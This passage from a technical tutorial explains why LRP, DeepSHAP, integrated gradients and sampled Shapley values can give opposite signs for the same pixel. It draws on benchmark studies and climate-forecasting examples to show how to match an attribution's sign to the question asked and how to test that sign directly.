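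The Shapley value of a patch can differ from the sum of its pixels' Shapley values. Suppose three pixels, two in patch A and one in patch B, have an interaction of 0.6. If Shapley values are calculated by pixel, each pixel gets 0.2, so patch A's sum is 0.4. If they are calculated by patch, A and B get 0.3 each. When the DeepSHAP sum and the sampled value are both close to zero, a difference in sign may come from this regrouping rather than from an error in DeepSHAP.

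With the values of all four methods for the same patch, you can narrow down the cause:

| LRP-z | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley value | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | − | − | The network's response bends between the reference and the image |
| + | − | + | + | DeepSHAP loses accuracy as it chains multipliers through the layers |
| + | − | − | + | DeepSHAP and integrated gradients both divide an interaction unequally |
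| + | + | + | − | An interaction that only the partial images reveal |

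## Decide which sign to rely on

Which sign to rely on depends on your question. Readers of a heatmap usually want to know what a small change to a pixel would do, what the pixel contributes compared with zero, or what it contributes compared with typical data.

### Match the sign to the question

These questions can have different answers in the same network. In the curvature example, the logit was f = y − x + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which equals 0.8 for the image's values of x = 0.8 and y = 1. LRP-z gives x a relevance of +0.8, and a typical value of x might be 0.9.

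| Question | New value of x | New logit | Answer | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would slight brightening do? | 0.81 | 0.81 | It would raise the logit | No direct answer |
| What does x contribute compared with zero? | 0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 with a zero reference |
| What does x contribute compared with its typical value? | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 with a reference of 0.9 |

The positive sign from LRP-z is right for the first question and wrong for the other two.

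The plain gradient is the best guide to the effect of a small change in a pixel. LRP-z adds nothing useful for this purpose and may confuse, because its sign also depends on whether the pixel's value is positive or negative.

To measure a contribution compared with zero, you can use DeepSHAP with a zero reference, or sampled Shapley values if the region matters enough. LRP-z also measures this in a linear model. In the three-unit network, DeepSHAP and LRP-z both gave x₁ a relevance of +0.5, while its exact Shapley value was −0.25. But setting x₁ to zero in the complete image lowers the logit from 1.5 to 1, so +0.5 correctly describes its effect there. Which sign to rely on therefore depends on whether "contribution" means the effect in the complete image or the average over partial images.

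DeepSHAP is the better choice for measuring a contribution relative to typical data, provided its background set contains such data. LRP-z can measure this only if zero is the typical value after preprocessing, and even then curvature can reverse the sign. "Typical" also needs a definition, because the choice of background can change the sign. In the global-temperature study, the Himalayas had positive relevance compared with 1850–1880 and negative relevance compared with 2070–2100.

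Neither map shows what would happen if a region became 5 °C warmer, because that is neither a small change nor a return to the reference. That question needs a different calculation. An LRP-α1β0 map can't be used to answer any question about opposing evidence.

### A network with known signs

Some tests of attribution methods train a network on a task with known answers and assume that it uses the intended features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* why this assumption is risky. They trained a network on images with one object in the centre and another near the edge, and it classified every image correctly. When they showed it only one of the objects, it was always right with the edge object but right only half the time with the central one, which is no better than chance.

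They therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand. The main network receives an image with four patches of different colours on a very dark grey background, and classifies the image by the colour with the most pixels. Its first layers detect the colours and the next ones count the pixels, so each colour's logit corresponds to its pixel count. After the softmax, adding a pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, and adding a pixel of another colour lowers it. The correct values are +1 for pixels of the winning colour, −1 for pixels of the other three and 0 for the background.

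Zhang and colleagues scored each map by its precision, the share of its attribution that falls on the right pixels, and its recall, the share of the correct attribution that it recovers. The F1 score combines the two, and a method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5. DeepSHAP passes when signs are ignored, but fails both when its positive values are compared with the positive pixels and when its negative values are compared with the negative pixels.

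A map with random signs would score close to the pass mark. Suppose every coloured pixel has the right magnitude, but its sign is set by a coin toss. The map's unsigned F1 is 1. If half the pixels should be positive and half negative, its F1 on each signed test is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP finds the relevant pixels but can't reliably tell which way they push the output. Their appendix gives reasons for doubting that this holds in general. They ran DeepSHAP on the softmax probability with an all-black reference, and never with the true background colour on this task. At least four causes could have produced the wrong signs:

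- **Reference input:** The correct signs assume that a missing pixel turns dark grey, with red, green and blue values of 20. DeepSHAP compared each pixel with black, where all three are 0.
- **Unseen colours:** Zhang and colleagues built in an unpredictable reaction to any colour other than the four patch colours and the background, to imitate trained networks that receive unfamiliar inputs. Black triggers this reaction.
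- **Softmax:** If the logits are raw pixel counts, a lead of 20 pixels over one rival already gives a probability above 0.99999999. A single pixel then has almost no effect.
- **Approximation:** The colour detector responds only if red, green and blue all match. DeepSHAP may divide such interactions wrongly.

Switching to the logit would remove the softmax, but it would also change the correct value for pixels of the losing colours from −1 to 0, because those pixels don't affect the winning colour's logit.

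Results for integrated gradients show how much the reference can matter. The method fails with a black reference but passes with the dark grey one, although the two colours look almost the same. With the black reference, it also gives background pixels random positive and negative values.

In another of their tasks, zero is the true reference. A hand-built network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30. DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and LRP all rank the white pixels above the black ones almost perfectly. DeepSHAP gives black pixels zero with this reference, so the white pixels ranked above them must be positive, which is the correct sign. But no pixel in this task has a negative correct value. The frames benchmark does include such pixels, and DeepSHAP got most signs right there on a background of zeros.

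One result suggests that the reference does not fully explain the difference in sign. Zhang and colleagues also turned random groups of pixels black in the colour task and compared the effect on the probability with the sum of each group's attributions. For DeepSHAP, the correlation was negative. The test used the same replacement colour and output as DeepSHAP, so its values seem to have been poor even as estimates of the effect of turning pixels black.

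The experiment doesn't show that LRP is any better, because the rankings for the colour task leave it out.

### Different signs from the same zero

Higgs and colleagues test LRP and Shapley values on the same network, which has three hidden layers of ReLU neurons and forecasts the three Lorenz-63 variables a short time ahead. Its inputs are standardised, so zero is the mean state. Input×gradient and LRP therefore use the mean as their reference, and Higgs and colleagues chose the same reference for integrated gradients and exact Shapley values.

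They call the first group "implicit-baseline" methods and the second "explicit-baseline" methods, which suggests that the reference causes the difference, but both groups have the same reference for this network. The methods differ because input×gradient uses the slope at one state, while integrated gradients and Shapley values use averages. It is worth checking whether the inputs were standardised before attributing opposite signs to the reference.

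Higgs and colleagues calculated the attributions of all three inputs for all three outputs at 500 states and correlated the methods with each other. Input×gradient had these correlations with the LRP rules:

| LRP rule | Signed values | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε and LRP-γ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

They used LRP-α1β0 in only one layer and LRP-ε in the others, so this map could still contain both signs. The correlation would probably be lower with LRP-α1β0 in every layer. They advise against LRP-α1β0 when the sign matters in a regression task.

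The signed values of plain slopes had almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.02) with those of the group that contains input×gradient and LRP. This makes sense for standardised data, where about half of the values are negative and multiplying by them reverses the sign of the slope. So someone who reads red in an LRP map of such data as "warming here would raise the output" could be wrong about half the time.

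In the earlier comparison with the Lorenz equations, each group's signs matched those of the other group's reference in only 65 to 76% of cases, excluding the smallest quarter of the reference values, whose signs are mostly noise. If the equation-based references also measure from the mean, switching between a slope and an average changes about a quarter to a third of the clear signs, even with the same reference point.

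The choice of background set can make the two questions more similar. When Higgs and colleagues filled in missing values from real states near the one being explained, the pattern of important inputs resembled that of the plain slopes. So a background set of real examples similar to the one being explained may suit a question about small, realistic changes better than a sample of the whole dataset.

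The sign may also be right for the network but wrong for the physical system. The explanations agreed least with the equations in the stable parts of the system, where the forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if its slopes are wrong. A climate scientist who wants to know whether North Atlantic cooling really indicates a certain decade needs physical evidence as well as a heatmap.

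### Why attributions can't settle questions about small changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can be no better than guessing at how a network behaves near the input. Their theorem applies under three conditions:

1. The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then a pixel's attribution depends only on its own function.
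2. Some reference values lie outside the small range around the pixel's value that the question is about.
3. The possible networks can have any piecewise linear shape outside that range. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the pixel gets brighter. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the person recognises each of the two cases, measured on the least favourable networks. The theorem says that

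specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The two rates therefore add up to at most 1, which is also what a coin toss achieves.

The proof changes the network far from the image until the attribution has any desired value, while its behaviour near the image stays the same. Here are two networks with a single pixel x:

- Network A outputs 0.5 − 3x up to x = 0.2, and x − 0.3 above that.
- Network B outputs 0.5 − 2x up to x = 0.2, and 0.3 − x above that.

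Networks A and B both output 0.5 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.3. For an image with x = 0.3 and a zero reference, any complete method must therefore give the pixel 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 in both networks. But a slight increase in the pixel's brightness raises the output of A and lowers that of B.

Bilodeau and colleagues name SHAP and integrated gradients, not DeepSHAP. But in this example completeness alone determines the attribution, so DeepSHAP also gives −0.5 in both networks. LRP-z distinguishes the networks, giving +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. It isn't complete in the theorem's sense because it assigns part of the relevance to the biases.

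The pixel does lower the output of both networks by 0.5 compared with zero, so the theorem doesn't make −0.5 wrong. Trained networks may also be better behaved than the theorem's worst cases. If you know that the model is linear, you can get the exact slope by dividing the attribution by the pixel's difference from the reference. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, whereas complete and linear methods may not.

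They also looked at average cases, including models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time.

For n = 2 and reference values of −0.8 and 0.8, the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.36a − 1. The slope is positive and the attribution negative when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. This rate depends heavily on the reference values. If both are 0.8, the attribution becomes 0.36a − 0.2, and the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

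To see whether real networks behave this way, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature increased or when it decreased. They predicted the answer from whether the attribution was above a threshold.

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image tests used a version of SHAP that blocks out groups of pixels, not DeepSHAP.

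The prediction rule may explain part of this result. In a linear model with a weight of +2, a feature below its mean has a negative SHAP value, even though increasing it raises the output. So the rule would often fail even with exact attributions. This may be why integrated gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum rather than zero, which was the mean for the tabular data. No value lies below the minimum, so each feature's attribution has the same sign as its average slope along the path. But this problem can't explain why plain gradients also failed on images.

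### Why retraining doesn't show which sign is right

Remove and retrain, a common test that Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, can also count correct negative signs against a method. The test removes the pixels with the highest attributions from every image, retrains the network on what is left so that it gets used to missing pixels, and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method.

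Cai and colleagues point out that this procedure leaves the most negative pixels in the images, and that these pixels often contain much information about the class. Fur, for example, may count for "dog" and against "cat". The test then removes fur from the dog photographs but leaves it in the cat photographs. If 40 cat photographs and 60 dog photographs showed fur, the share of photographs with fur that are of cats rises from 40% to 100% after the removal. The retrained network can now identify cats by their fur, so its accuracy stays high and the attribution method gets a poor score.

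Cai and colleagues used three image datasets to test plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three methods scored worse than random removal. When Cai and colleagues instead kept only the pixels with the highest attributions, integrated gradients performed best on all three datasets.

Another remedy is to remove pixels in order of absolute attribution. In one comparison, accuracy was then 6% lower than after random removal, as expected if the method had found the relevant pixels.

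Neither remedy checks whether the signs are correct. Ranking by absolute value discards them, and keeping the highest values tests only whether the most positive pixels are informative. Retraining also produces a new network, which may use a pixel differently from the network you want to explain.

Cai and colleagues tested close relatives of DeepSHAP and LRP, but not the two methods themselves. Expected gradients averages over a background set, as DeepSHAP does, and input×gradient is closely related to LRP. The study compared accuracy after keeping the top-ranked pixels with accuracy after removing them, retraining only the last layer. A larger gap means the method separates relevant from irrelevant pixels better.

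| Network | Input×gradient | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 13.0 | 20.7 |
| SwinT (a transformer) | 2.1 | 15.6 |

This is some evidence that a background set helps find the relevant pixels, but it isn't evidence of which method has the right sign at a given pixel.

### Test the change directly

The most direct way to settle the sign is to make the change that the question describes and measure the output.

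1. **State the change in numbers.** For example, "this patch 0.5 °C warmer" or "this patch at its average for 1850–1880".
2. **Change only those pixels.** Keep the rest of the image and use the same logit as for the two maps.
3. **Calculate the difference.** For a question about a change, subtract the original logit from the new one. For a contribution compared with a reference, subtract the new logit from the original one.
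4. **Repeat the test with other suitable values.** To compare with typical data, replace the patch with the same patch from many background images. Report the average and how often the difference is positive.

This measures the effect in the complete image. If you want the average over partial images, use sampled Shapley values instead.

It helps to test small changes in both directions, because the answer may not have a single sign. In the colour network, a pixel counts only if its red, green and blue values match exactly, so making a matching pixel one step redder or one step less red lowers the count. Changes can also be too small. When Bilodeau and colleagues varied features by less than 1% of their range, they ran into rounding problems, and in some cases the output didn't change at all. Changing a whole patch or using double precision can help.

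Testing one specific change takes only two runs of the network, but testing every combination of changes takes far more. For ten pixels that may each vary by 5%, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of networks whose output can change by over 1%. Their estimate assumes a limit on how steep the network can be.

#### When the changed image is unfamiliar

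The main weakness of direct tests is that the network may react to the artificial image instead of the missing information. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the insertion metric, which starts from a black image, adds pixels in order of their attribution and records how the probability of the class rises. They ranked eight attribution methods by this metric and compared the ranking with one based on the known correct values. They did the same for two other tests, one that deletes pixels in order and one that changes random groups. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings:

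| Test | Network reacts to unseen colours | Network ignores unseen colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Random groups | 0.65 | 0.81 |

When the network reacts to unseen colours, the insertion ranking has almost no relation to the correct ranking. On the insertion metric, DeepSHAP ranks last of the eight methods for the first network and best for the second. This difference also suggests that the reaction to black caused much of DeepSHAP's problem with signs.

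The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the correct ranking for the first network is based only on positive pixels, while the one for the second uses all coloured pixels. With eight methods, a correlation of 0.42 could also easily arise by chance. Recalculating the insertion correlations from the rankings printed in the appendix gives −0.36 and 0.76, a larger gap in the same direction.

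Tests of this kind also give conflicting results on ordinary networks. Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 methods using 20 metrics, 11 of which measure how well a map reflects the network's behaviour. On photographs and other two-dimensional images, the average ranks on these 11 metrics were 4.8 for DeepSHAP, 7.1 for input×gradient and 12.5 for LRP. On three-dimensional medical scans, input×gradient ranked better than DeepSHAP, at 5.8 against 9.4. LRP ranked first on one metric for two-dimensional images and fourteenth on insertion. A good score on one such metric is therefore weak evidence that a method's signs are right.

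A direct test of one region is more trustworthy if the changed image could plausibly occur. For physical data, Higgs and colleagues suggest changing related variables together, such as neighbouring grid points or physically linked fields. For a temperature map, that could mean moving a whole weather pattern instead of warming a single point.

It also helps to try several replacements, such as the average, a smoothed version and patches from real maps. If replacements meant to test the same thing give different signs, the network may be reacting to how the patch was replaced. As a control, you can replace the patch with one from a very similar map. If the logit changes about as much as in the real test, the edges of the patch may be causing the effect.

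Setting the standardised values in the North Atlantic cold patch to zero would show what its temperatures contributed compared with the training mean. Replacing them with values from the same patch in a simulated year in the 2030s would show what the temperatures contributed compared with that decade. The second test needs several years and simulations, because a single year also contains chance weather.
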